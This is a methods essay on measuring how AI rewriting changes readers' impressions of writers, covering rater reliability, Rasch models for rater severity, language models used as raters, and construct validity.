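Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, ran a complete decision study on essays in Chinese. Thirty students at US colleges each wrote two stories based on pictures and replies to two emails, for a total of 120 essays. Two trained human raters and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every essay from 0 to 6.

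The researchers estimated the variance components separately for human and AI raters. They then predicted the generalizability coefficient for 16 designs, with one to four tasks of each type and one to four raters. The table combines the published components for a design in which each student does two tasks of each type and two raters score all four essays.

| Variance of a student's average score | Human raters | AI raters |
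|---|---|---|
| Differences between students | 0.349 | 0.313 |
| Student-by-task error | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| Student-by-rater error | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Remaining error | 0.010 | 0.044 |

For human raters, the coefficient is 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.080) = 0.81. Song and colleagues report 0.71 for the AI raters, although the components they print give about 0.68. In both groups, the tasks are the largest source of error, because a student who does well on one email may do badly on the next. More raters cannot reduce that error, so even an unlimited number of human raters would raise the coefficient only from 0.81 to 0.88.

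More tasks can make up for fewer raters. A single human rater needs at least four tasks of each type to reach 0.8, while a pair needs only two. Both designs require eight scores per student, but students have to write twice as much with a single rater.

The usual check on raters compares their scores for the same text, so it misses the error that comes from the choice of task. Two human raters' scores for the same essay correlated at 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails. A single score predicted how a student would do on another task with another rater less well, with coefficients of only 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails. For AI raters, the corresponding figures fell from 0.54 to 0.39 for stories and from 0.65 to 0.29 for emails. Similarly, close agreement among readers about the resident's comment on the road closure is weak evidence of how she comes across when she writes about schools.

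The comparison between human and AI raters is less certain than the lesson about tasks. Two people give only a rough estimate of how much human raters differ. The AI figures describe a model picked at random from seven that varied widely in ability, so the best of the seven may have been considerably more reliable than these figures. All seven models are also now old.

Adding AI raters did not always make the average rating more reliable. For emails, the average of one human and two AI raters was less reliable than that of one human and one AI rater, because the weaker AI scores made up two-thirds of the average instead of half.

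A decision study of AI raters can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that raters' errors cancel out as more raters are added. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 AI models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed more with one another than with human experts, and combining their ratings made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned. A mistake that all the models share looks like reliable variation between texts, so adding models raises the coefficient without making the scores more accurate.

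### Dividing a fixed budget

Recommendations for how to divide a fixed number of ratings among texts seem to conflict. Riley and colleagues simulated studies in which either one translator marked each document, or two translators marked each of half as many documents. They recommend one rating per item, but say other kinds of evaluation may differ. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one measure in every dataset they tested, but the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

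These findings conflict largely because the studies had different aims. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average scores, and for an average, rating a new document adds more information than rating an old one again. *Forest vs Tree* found that having many raters helped most with measures that depend on the full distribution of people's answers, which a single rating cannot show. A researcher who suspects that AI removes the phrases readers disagree about therefore needs many readers per text, even if the average distortion is well established.

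For the average distortion, the best number of readers also depends on what the texts cost. If a pair of texts costs as much as c ratings, counting one reader's answers about one text as one rating, then each pair costs c + 2n ratings in total. The average distortion over N pairs has a variance of (60 + 600/n)/N. For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

n = √(c × 300/60) = √(5c)

where 300 is the error variance of a single rating and 60 is the variance of true distortions. If a pair costs as much as 20 ratings, because someone has to be paid to write a paragraph and check another, the best number is ten readers per text. If the pairs already exist and cost nothing, it is one. The exact number matters little. With a budget worth 10,000 ratings and c = 20, the standard error is 0.69 points with ten readers per text and 0.73 with either five or twenty.

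To estimate an average, researchers should hire about √(5c) readers per text, replacing 5 with the ratio from their own pilot, and spend the rest of the budget on more writers and topics. To support a claim about one text, they should use the budget only for readers of that text and its counterpart, and stop hiring when the standard error is less than half the smallest distortion they would act on.

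## Correcting for how readers use the scale

Some disagreement between readers comes from their habits in using the scale. Hiring more readers averages this out, but researchers can also estimate each reader's habits from the other texts he rated and correct for them. In the invented case, readers' general generosity has a variance of 80. With ten readers per text, it contributes 8 of the 30 points of error variance in a text's score. Removing all of it would raise dependability from 100/130 = 0.77 to 100/122 = 0.82. Without the correction, reaching 0.82 would take 14 readers per text.

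### Rater effects and how they show in the data

A *rater effect* is a habit in how a reader uses the scale that shifts his ratings regardless of the text. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two that researchers often measure. Severity is the habit of giving lower ratings than other people do, and centrality is the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. The table adds others and gives their usual effect on measured distortion.

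| Habit | How it shows | Effect on distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | Ratings are lower or higher than other readers' ratings of the same texts | Cancels if he rates both texts, otherwise adds noise |
| Avoiding the extremes | Ratings rarely leave the middle of the scale | Shrinks it |
| Favouring the extremes | Ratings pile up at both ends | Enlarges it |
| Drift | Ratings change in level or consistency as he goes on | Adds noise, or a bias if one kind of text tends to come later |
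| Careless answering | Very fast answers, long runs of one answer, or no relation to other people's ratings | Shrinks it |
| Treating groups of writers differently | The gap between his ratings and other people's depends on who seems to have written the text | Can go either way |

Subtracting one of a reader's ratings from another removes severity but not centrality. If a reader squeezes all his answers into the middle half of the slider, a 15-point difference becomes 7.5 points, even if he rates both of the resident's texts.

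When readers treat groups of writers differently, it makes sense to correct only for the ways in which one reader departs from the others. Suppose readers tend to think that people who write in dialect are less sure of their views. This may be prejudice, but if councillors and neighbours share it, it is part of how the resident comes across, and an AI text that hides her dialect changes their impression of her. A researcher who corrected for the prejudice would remove an effect that the study is meant to measure.

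### The many-facet Rasch model

John Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, published in 1989, estimates the level of each text and the severity of each reader at the same time. It applies to ratings in ordered categories, such as "doubtful", "fairly sure" and "certain", so a researcher with answers from a 0–100 slider would first have to group them into bands. For any two neighbouring categories, the model is

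log(P(higher) / P(lower)) = text level − item difficulty − reader severity − category threshold

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the reader picks the higher category rather than the lower one. The text level is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how confident the writer seems. Item difficulty accounts for differences between questions, since readers agree less readily that a writer is "certain of every point" than that she "has a view". Reader severity is positive for harsh readers and negative for lenient ones. The category threshold is the extra difficulty of the step from the lower category to the higher one, so the step from "fairly sure" to "certain" can be harder than the step before it. All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds.

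Suppose a text has a level of 1, two readers have severities of −0.5 and +1.0, and the other terms are 0. The lenient reader's log-odds are 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, so if he picks one of the two categories, the probability that he picks the higher one is e^1.5/(1 + e^1.5) = 0.82. The severe reader's log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, so his probability is 0.50. Their severities differ by 1.5 logits, so the lenient reader's odds of picking the higher one are e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the severe reader's, whichever text they read.

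Three categories, scored 0, 1 and 2, have two thresholds between them. If these are −1 and +1, the lenient reader gives this text an average score of 1.57 and the severe reader gives it 1.00, so a plain average would depend on which of them read it. The model accounts for both scores with a single text level of 1.

Thresholds can also describe centrality if each reader has his own. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version. The farther apart a reader's thresholds are, the more often he picks the middle category. With thresholds of −1 and +1, the severe reader picks it 58% of the time, but with −2 and +2 he would pick it 79% of the time. If an AI model's rewrite then raised the text's level from 1 to 2, his average score would rise by 0.40 in the first case and by only 0.22 in the second. Because the rating model includes each reader's thresholds, it can give the same estimate of the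 change in the text in both cases.

### Linking readers and checking the fit

The model can separate the levels of the texts from the severities of the readers only if shared texts link the readers. Suppose Anna and Ben read all the comments from the north side of town, Carl and Dee read all the comments from the south side, and the northern comments get higher ratings. The northern writers may be more confident, or Anna and Ben may be more lenient. Adding 1 to the level of every southern text and 1 to the severities of Carl and Dee leaves every predicted rating unchanged, so no amount of data from this design could show which explanation is right.

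If all four readers also rate a few of the same comments, we can compare their severity. The links can be indirect. For example, Anna and Carl might both rate one text, and Carl and Dee another. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per text, but warn that repeated ratings are not enough unless the groups of readers overlap. In Study 1 by Röttger and colleagues, readers saw varying combinations of paragraphs, which should connect nearly everyone through chains of shared texts.

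Fit statistics show where the model's predictions fail. For each rating, the researcher subtracts the expected score from the actual score and divides by the standard deviation that the model predicts. In the three-category example, the lenient reader's expected score is 1.57 with a standard deviation of 0.55, so a rating of 0 would be 2.85 standard deviations below expectation. The squares of these residuals should average about 1 for each reader. A much higher average suggests erratic, possibly careless answers, and a much lower one suggests answers that are too predictable, perhaps because the reader gives nearly everything the same rating.

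A reader's ratings can fit the model poorly for different reasons. A reader who takes the resident's plain style as a sign of confidence will have large residuals on every plainly written text, and so will someone who clicks at random. Only the random clicker should be dropped. Response times or a second round of ratings can help tell the two apart.

### Readers who differ in consistency or change over time

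The standard model assumes that all readers are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes this assumption by multiplying the whole right side of the equation by a slope that depends on both the reader and the question. Suppose two texts have levels of +1 and −1 and all the other terms are 0. A reader with a slope of 2 picks the higher category with a probability of 0.88 for the first text and 0.12 for the second. For a reader with a slope of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. The first reader's ratings contain far more information about the texts, so they get more weight in the estimates.

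Their model also lets a reader be harsher on some texts than on others. In the dynamic version, this local bias can depend on the level of the previous text, so that an average paragraph seems hesitant after a very forceful one. The reader's slope can also change smoothly as he works through the texts, which would capture learning at the start and tiredness at the end. Mignemi and colleagues illustrate the model with a study in which people rated smells and the researchers recorded the order of the samples.

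Such flexibility needs a lot of data. Ten paragraphs per reader are too few to trace one person's fatigue reliably, although thousands of readers together can show a typical pattern. A simpler check may be enough when measuring an average distortion. Röttger and colleagues controlled for whether the previous paragraph was AI text or human writing, and the distortions stayed essentially the same. Contrast between the two kinds of text is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though one paragraph could still influence the next in other ways.

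### What the correction adds to a mixed model

The mixed-effects regressions in Study 1 already include a simple correction, an adjustment for each reader that equals the reader's severity with the sign reversed. For the five attributes with ordered categories, such as income, the regressions work in log-odds, but they compare all the categories above a given level with all those below it, rather than two adjacent categories at a time.

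The two methods differ mainly in purpose. Study 1's regressions estimate the average effect of AI and treat severity as a nuisance. A Rasch analysis also gives a corrected level for every text, combines several questions into one scale and tests whether the categories work as intended. Rasch analysts are also stricter about poor fit. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that these analysts treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the readers or the quality they are rating, rather than a reason to change the model until it fits.

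Correcting for readers' severity matters little for the average distortion when researchers assign texts to readers at random, because harsh and lenient readers are then spread evenly over both kinds of text. The correction helps somewhat when rating a single text. In the invented example, a reader's average over ten texts measures his severity with a reliability of roughly 80 / (80 + 220/10) = 0.78, so correcting for that average would remove about three-quarters of the severity variance and raise dependability from 0.77 to 0.81.

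The correction matters most when there are few readers and no random assignment, as is common when companies hire people to label AI outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and AI models, on four seven-point scales. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

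T5 was the best AI model by raw average. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. One of those two may have had a lower raw average because the severe, central rater scored many of its summaries.

The new ranking is less secure than it looks, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each source of summaries separately. Without something to link them, the separate fits don't share a common zero point. The researchers could not estimate a version that included the source as a further term. They call their results a proof of concept, but the results do show that a ranking can depend on how the analysis treats the raters, which is a good reason to report results with and without a correction.

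### When disagreement is a real difference of view

These corrections all assume that readers are trying to report the same thing. If a reader gives low ratings because he applies a different standard, subtracting his severity removes his opinion from the result. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes three psychiatrists who disagreed in this way.

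The psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They had a detailed scoring guide and had practised together for 90 minutes. The reliability of a single rater, calculated much like dependability, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities. It was lowest for boundaries and disclaimers, or how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI system. Rater A's scores for this quality averaged 3.8 out of 5, and Rater C's averaged 2.1. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2.

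Interviews explained the gap. Rater C gave high marks only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

A Rasch analysis would classify Rater C as severe and effectively raise C's ratings by about 1.7 points. This would remove C's objection, which applied to nearly every response, because a severity correction removes objections that apply to everything. C would also have almost no influence on which responses scored best, because nearly all of C's ratings were identical. Jafari and colleagues argue that leaving the ratings uncorrected is not much better, since the average of the three raters reflects a standard that none of them holds.

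Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each standard is. The interviews also came after the ratings, so the explanations may be tidier than the reasoning at the time. But Rater C's account fits the numbers closely, and the psychiatrists differed in more than severity. The correlation between empathy and boundary ratings was 0.90 for Rater B and 0.05 for Rater C. Shifting one person's ratings up or down cannot produce that difference. Part of the low reliability may also come from how little the responses varied. If hardly any contained an explicit reminder, the raters had few differences to agree on.

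Researchers who want to keep the correction can reply that when the same reader rates both texts, his severity cancels out of the distortion, so removing it takes nothing from his view of what the AI changed. The objection is stronger against claims about absolute scores, such as that a response is safe enough to publish, because how high or low a reader rates overall may be what he wants to express.

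Another reply is that raw averages do not protect minorities or respect their standards either. When each text has only a few readers, chance determines which texts the demanding readers rate, so their standard lowers the scores of only those texts.

Better questions can also separate facts from standards. One question could ask whether a response says that it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists could probably agree on the answer. A second could ask whether what it says about this is adequate. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have resolved the disagreement, and they are probably right about the second question, but splitting the question would at least show what the psychiatrists disagreed about.

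Finally, researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement is error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) provides a statistical framework for this, in which a label can depend on how ambiguous the item is, on the labeller's lasting tendencies and on temporary lapses caused by, for example, tiredness. On subjective tasks, it can also depend on the labeller's own interpretation of the item, which is not an error.

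They applied the framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first and written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people assessed everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. An error could then be defined either as a label that differed from the consensus or as one that the person who gave it later rejected, along with their reason for it.

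The fitted odds imply an error rate for a typical labeller and item of about 18% under the first definition and about 7% under the second. So labellers often disagreed with the consensus and still stood by their answer two months later. Errors under the first definition varied more between items than between labellers, while errors under the second varied almost entirely between labellers. Four labellers are too few to measure differences between them well, and some may have recognised their own reasons.

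Chew and colleagues also propose checking which people accept each other's reasoning. If everyone struggles with the same items, there may be one shared standard that is hard to apply. If some pairs of people regularly accept each other's reasons and reject other people's, there may be several standards. A study of AI text could do the same by asking readers to explain a few of their ratings. One reader might write that the resident is unsure because she says "I don't know", and another that only a confident person would admit not knowing. If both give the same ratings a month later, neither rating is a mistake.

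When a study finds such groups of readers, it should report their results separately. An average distortion of +15 could combine +22 among three-quarters of readers with −6 among the rest, who distrust polished prose. Correcting for severity would not hide this difference, because it lies in how readers react to the change, but reporting only the average would hide it.

### Language models as substitute readers

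Language models can rate thousands of paragraphs cheaply, and researchers can use the same methods to examine how they rate. Sachdeva and Boudol did so with social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. The survey's ten questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments.

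The researchers built one scale from the human ratings and another from the models' ratings. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but their levels differed. In a separate analysis of 70 comments, all nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they more readily found signs of hatefulness.

The models' severity also depended on what they were rating. They were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but stricter than expected on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Relative to people's ratings of the same comments, all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than comments about other groups. Of 126 such adjustments for particular models and groups, 82 were statistically significant. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models stricter, and the change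 was significant for the four least capable.

The use of categories differed too. On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one before, so each category in turn becomes the most likely answer as comments get worse. For the three most extreme questions, the models' thresholds were out of order, so some categories were never the most likely answer. The models still agreed well with one another on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), even though the scale did not work. People had also had trouble with some of these scales, which is why several categories in the collection had been merged.

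An audit of AI essay markers found even larger differences in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, then had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human marks and the most severe scored them 189 points below, a range of 219 points. The models' correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone choosing a model by its correlation would not have noticed these differences in severity.

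The human marks are an imperfect standard because they came from websites where students practise for the exam, but the range of 219 points doesn't depend on them. On a set of English essays, the average marks of two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models spread over 15 to 33% of it.

Even an offset of 189 points would not affect the measured distortion if the same model rated both the person's own text and the AI text, and was equally severe on each. The first condition fails if the model is updated between the two ratings. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points. A researcher who rated people's own texts with one version and AI texts with the next could mistake this shift for distortion.

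The second condition can't be assumed either. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models rated weak essays higher and strong essays lower than a human marker did. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A model that rates strong and weak texts too close together will underestimate how much an AI rewrite changes a text, and taking the difference between its two ratings does not correct for that.

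Correcting for severity did not reliably change which models agreed best with people, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction. Sunkavalli also predicted that version updates would shift severity but leave agreement intact, but agreement changed too in four of the five cases. A researcher who tracked only agreement would therefore often have noticed that something was wrong, but not whether marks had risen or fallen.

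### Machine impressions of people

Rating how likeable a person seems is closer to forming an impression of a writer than rating essays or hateful comments is. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 language models read descriptions of 12 fictional students and rate how likeable and easy to get on with each one seemed. The models ranked the students almost identically, but their average ratings ranged from 3.9 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and some spread their ratings more than twice as widely as others.

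In a further study, 198 people and 14 models rated shorter descriptions of six of these characters, recast as employees. The rankings were again consistent, but the models rated the attractive characters higher than people did and the unattractive ones lower. A reader who rates this way would exaggerate distortion, whereas some of Sunkavalli's essay markers would understate it, so researchers can't assume in advance which way a reader's ratings will be off. The rankings were also easier to agree on because the researchers had designed the characters to be clearly appealing, mixed or unappealing. Real paragraphs about a road closure differ much less.

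A model can also match people's ratings by relying on different cues. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, asked 27 AI models to judge personality from 15-second videos and compared their answers with human viewers' impressions. The models also answered questions about the behaviour in each video, such as when an expression changed. On average, 51% of the correct ratings came without adequate answers about the behaviour, compared with around 15% for the best commercial models. People might also fail some of these questions, but a model that relies on different cues may stop matching people when an AI rewrite changes one cue and leaves another alone.

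Greater accuracy would not solve this problem. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality* (2026), a language model interviewed people and then scored five personality traits. Its scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.58 with a questionnaire the same people had filled in, which is higher than strangers' ratings usually do. That accuracy could be a fault in a study of distortion, because a model that can infer the resident's real doubts from her AI text is a poor guide to what her councillor will think.

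### What to check before machine readers replace people

Most validation studies report how well a model's ratings correlate with people's. For measuring distortion, it is more important that the model and people agree on the difference between the ratings of a writer's own text and the AI text. Suppose people rate the resident's confidence at 55 from her own text and 70 from the AI text, while a model gives 40 and 62. The model rates both texts too low, but the AI text by less, so it estimates a distortion of +22 instead of +15. If it does the same for other writers, its ratings could correlate very well with people's within each kind of text and still overestimate the effect of AI by 7 points.

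Detecting such an error requires people and the model to rate the same pairs. In the invented case, 100 pairs with ten human readers per text would take 2,000 ratings and estimate the average error with a standard error of about 1 point. Researchers should repeat the comparison for each attribute and each group of writers that matters, since Sachdeva and Boudol found that severity varied with the question and the group a comment was about. The pairs should include texts by several AI models, in case the model doing the rating gives higher ratings to the style of its own family.

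The instructions need checking as well, because a result can depend on how the prompt is worded. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol moved four AI raters' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. The shifts differed so much between raters that rankings from the two protocols could not be compared. Sunkavalli found that rewording the marking guide mostly preserved the order of severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

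If the checks reveal a stable offset, researchers can correct it using texts that people have also rated. In Sunkavalli's audit, correcting with 100 such essays reduced the models' typical error from 191 to 160 points, and using only ten reduced it to 167. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which shifting all the marks cannot remove. Asking the same model again also helped little, because its scores became more stable but stayed wrong in the same direction.

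A panel of models also can't show which texts will divide people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings that eight people and 17 small language models gave 1,600 summaries, and measured how far each summary's ratings departed from the Rasch models' predictions. The two panels' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of the departures, measured separately for each aspect of quality, correlated at only 0.15. With only the larger language models and the human experts, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for the departures. A researcher who asks people to rate only the texts that models disagree about will therefore miss many of the texts that people disagree about.

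Once a model has passed these checks, researchers should record its exact version and have it periodically re-rate a fixed set of texts. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably, while detecting the smallest took about 100. Re-rating a fixed set can't reveal changes in the models that write the texts, so people need to keep rating a random sample of new pairs, particularly when a new writing model comes into use.

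## Testing whether the ratings mean what is claimed

Suppose enough readers have rated the resident's two texts, a statistical model has adjusted for how harshly each reader rates, and the AI text still scores 15 points higher for confidence. Another panel would probably find a similar difference. But the readers may have been responding to smooth prose, or to a writer they liked. Researchers need evidence of construct validity, meaning that the ratings measure what they are meant to measure, before they can call this a difference in perceived confidence.

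### Where construct validity comes from

Some tests are easy to validate because their results can be compared with an outside criterion. A college can give applicants an entrance test and later correlate their scores with their exam results. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with harder cases, where no single criterion is good enough. It followed four years of work by an American Psychological Association committee on what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity, which Cronbach and Meehl group together, compare the test with an outside criterion. Content validity concerns whether the questions sample the subject properly. Construct validity is for the harder cases, such as tests of anxiety.

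How confident a writer seems is one such quality, but researchers can still test a measure of it by predicting how it relates to other things and checking whether the ratings fit. Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of relationships a nomological network, as Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network*. For perceived confidence, the network might include the predictions that adding "I don't know" to a paragraph lowers the rating, that correcting a misspelt street name barely changes it, and that readers expect a confident writer to hold the same view next month. Many researchers skip this work. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers who use the term "construct validity" ever quantify it, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

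The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that researchers validate an interpretation and use of a score, not the test itself, and that the consequences of using a measure are part of its validity. One objection is that misusing a temperature reading does not make the thermometer less accurate. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, made the approach more practical by treating validation as an argument. The researcher writes down every step from the score to the conclusion and tests the most doubtful steps hardest.

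### The claim and the links it depends on

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply this tradition to AI. They separate four levels that researchers often run together:

| Level | In a study of faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by a term | All the ways in which a text can be true or untrue to someone |
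| Systematized concept: an explicit definition | The difference between readers' average impressions of a writer from the AI text and from her own text |
| Measurement instruments | The questions, the readers' instructions and the regression |
| Measurements | +15 for the resident's confidence |

Separating the definition from the instrument lets people who know nothing about regression join the debate over what to measure. A resident can say whether "coming across as I would have done" is what she wants from a writing tool. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea to an instrument. For instance, crowdworkers for two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models had no definition of a stereotype precise enough for them to know whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

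The claim to test here is "this score shows how faithfully the text represents its writer". It holds only if

1. the writer's own text is the right standard,
2. the questions cover the ways in which a text can misrepresent someone,
3. readers understand the questions as the researcher does,
4. ratings of different attributes reflect different impressions,
5. the scores relate to other measures as they should, and
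6. the result extends to the readers, topics and AI models that the claim is about.

The choice of standard and the sampling of readers and topics are discussed above, but the other four links need their own tests. If one link fails, some conclusions can still hold. For example, if readers can't tell confidence from extremity, a researcher can still say that AI changed how strangers see the resident, but not that it made her seem more confident without making her seem more extreme. Wallach and colleagues stress that a measure validated in one context has to be checked again in another, so evidence that supports using the ratings to audit a writing tool does not automatically support using them to train one.

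### Whether the questions cover the idea

A questionnaire can leave out something important or include something irrelevant. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a list of phrases that demean social groups. People with disabilities might point out that the list omits phrases calling them "inspirational", which the researchers had not thought of as demeaning. Similarly, before settling on the questions for a study of AI text, researchers could show writers an AI version of their own paragraph and ask what a stranger reading it would get wrong about them.

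The 29 questions in Study 1 by Röttger and colleagues are about the writer and the quality of the prose, so an AI text could give different reasons from the resident's and still score well. The results also omit other qualities, such as whether she seems funny or sounds like someone who lives on the street.

An average over attributes, such as the 20-attribute average that Röttger and colleagues used to select pairs for Studies 4 and 5, is a reasonable summary of how much changed but a poor measure of how much the writer would mind. Suppose one AI text only makes the resident seem 20 points clearer, and another only makes her seem 20 points more extreme. Both have an average distortion of 20/20 = 1 point, even though writers in Study 1 mostly welcomed seeming clearer and objected to seeming more extreme. The average also counts an impression more than once if several questions measure it.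 If five of the 20 questions all respond to fluency, a 10-point change in how fluent the text seems adds 5 × 10/20 = 2.5 points to the average, while a 10-point change in stance alone adds 0.5.

### Whether readers understand the questions

Readers could take "extreme" to mean far from the political centre, strongly worded or unreasonable. Researchers can find out which meaning they used by asking a few dozen readers to explain their answers aloud, or to mark the words that decided them. If readers rate the resident's AI text as very extreme and give "the benefits for children's safety are clear" as the reason, they are responding to how certain the wording is, because supporting a road closure for the sake of schoolchildren is hardly an extreme position.

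The scale can cause the same confusion even if the wording is clear. In Study 3, Röttger and colleagues selected texts by predicted extremity, which they defined as the distance between the stance readers perceive and 50, the middle of the scale. On the version of this scale that writers used for their own opinion, 0 meant "strongly disagree", 50 "ambivalent" and 100 "strongly agree". Someone torn between two radical options belongs at 50, and so does someone quite certain that a compromise is best. A person who strongly agrees with a moderate proposal belongs near 100. The number therefore combines how firmly a writer holds a view with how far from the mainstream it is. If readers think an AI text expresses firmer agreement with a mild proposition, its writer counts as more extreme. "Polarised on this issue" would be a safer description of the result than "politically extreme".

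### Whether the attributes are distinct

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a table for testing whether measures with different names measure different things. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, notes that the table was partly an attempt to give researchers a practical method, which the nomological network lacked. Researchers measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods. Two measures of the same quality should agree even though the methods differ (convergent validity), and measures of different qualities should agree less (discriminant validity).

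In a hypothetical study of 200 texts, one panel uses sliders to rate each text for confidence and extremity. As a second measure of confidence, another panel estimates the chance that the writer would give the same opinion in a month. For extremity, it estimates how many of ten increasingly drastic traffic schemes the writer would support. The table shows the correlations across texts, with the reliability of each measure in brackets.

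| | Confidence, slider | Extremity, slider | Confidence, prediction | Extremity, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, slider | (0.80) | | | |
| Extremity, slider | 0.70 | (0.78) | | |
| Confidence, prediction | 0.50 | 0.48 | (0.75) | |
| Extremity, prediction | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.66 | (0.76) |

According to Lancaster University's glossary entry *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, the values in brackets should be among the highest in the table. They are, with the two measures of confidence correlating at 0.50 and the two measures of extremity at 0.49. But the extremity slider correlates almost as strongly with the second panel's judgments of *confidence*, at 0.48. If the attributes were distinct, the 0.48 and the 0.47 in the table would be much lower, perhaps 0.20. Readers in this study seem to report a single impression of forcefulness under two names.

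The correlations between different attributes are also higher when both are measured with the same method (0.70 and 0.66) than when they are measured with different methods. The difference comes from having the same people answer similar questions in the same way. With only sliders, researchers would have mistaken it for a link between the two attributes.

A study of distortion needs this table for changes in ratings as well as for the ratings themselves. Tall people tend to be heavy, but a diet changes weight without changing height. Similarly, writers who seem confident may also tend to seem extreme, but an AI rewrite might change only one of those impressions. To check, researchers would subtract the rating of the person's own text from the rating of the AI text for each impression, then correlate the differences.

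In the data of Röttger and colleagues, perceived extremity correlated at 0.60 with the writer's perceived confidence, 0.52 with perceived clarity and 0.28 with perceived knowledge. Squaring these figures gives a shared variation of 36%, 27% and 8%. Confidence and extremity are therefore far from identical, but they overlap too much for a researcher to treat changes in both as independent findings. Because of this overlap, reducing one distortion can also weaken others that writers like.

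The article does not specify whether these are correlations between single ratings or between the averages for each paragraph, and the difference matters. Suppose they are between single ratings, so that one reader supplies both numbers. In the invented case from earlier sections, two readers' ratings of the same text on the same attribute correlate at only 0.25. Researchers can correlate one reader's rating of confidence with another reader's rating of extremity and divide by this figure to estimate how closely the average impressions are related:

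correlation of average impressions = correlation across readers / √(0.25 × 0.25)

If the correlation across readers is 0.15, the average impressions correlate at 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. If it is 0.05, they correlate at only 0.20, and most of the original 0.60 arose because the same reader gave both ratings. Study 1's data would allow this test. About ten readers rated each paragraph, so half could supply the confidence ratings and the other half the extremity ratings.

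### Why ratings of different attributes go together

Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, identify five mechanisms that can make judgments of different qualities correlate. In two of them, the qualities themselves are linked, either because one causes the other or because something else causes both. The table treats these two together.

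| Explanation | How it would link confidence and extremity | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real co-occurrence | People with strong positions are also surer of them | Writers' stances and certainty are linked when no reader is involved |
| Shared meaning | Readers use the same words, such as "completely", to answer both questions | Readers can't separate the two even in texts written to be sure but moderate |
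| Halo | One overall impression of the writer raises both ratings | Changing readers' opinion of the writer moves both ratings while the text stays the same |
| Response style | Some readers put most answers near the ends of the slider | The correlation drops when different readers answer the two questions |

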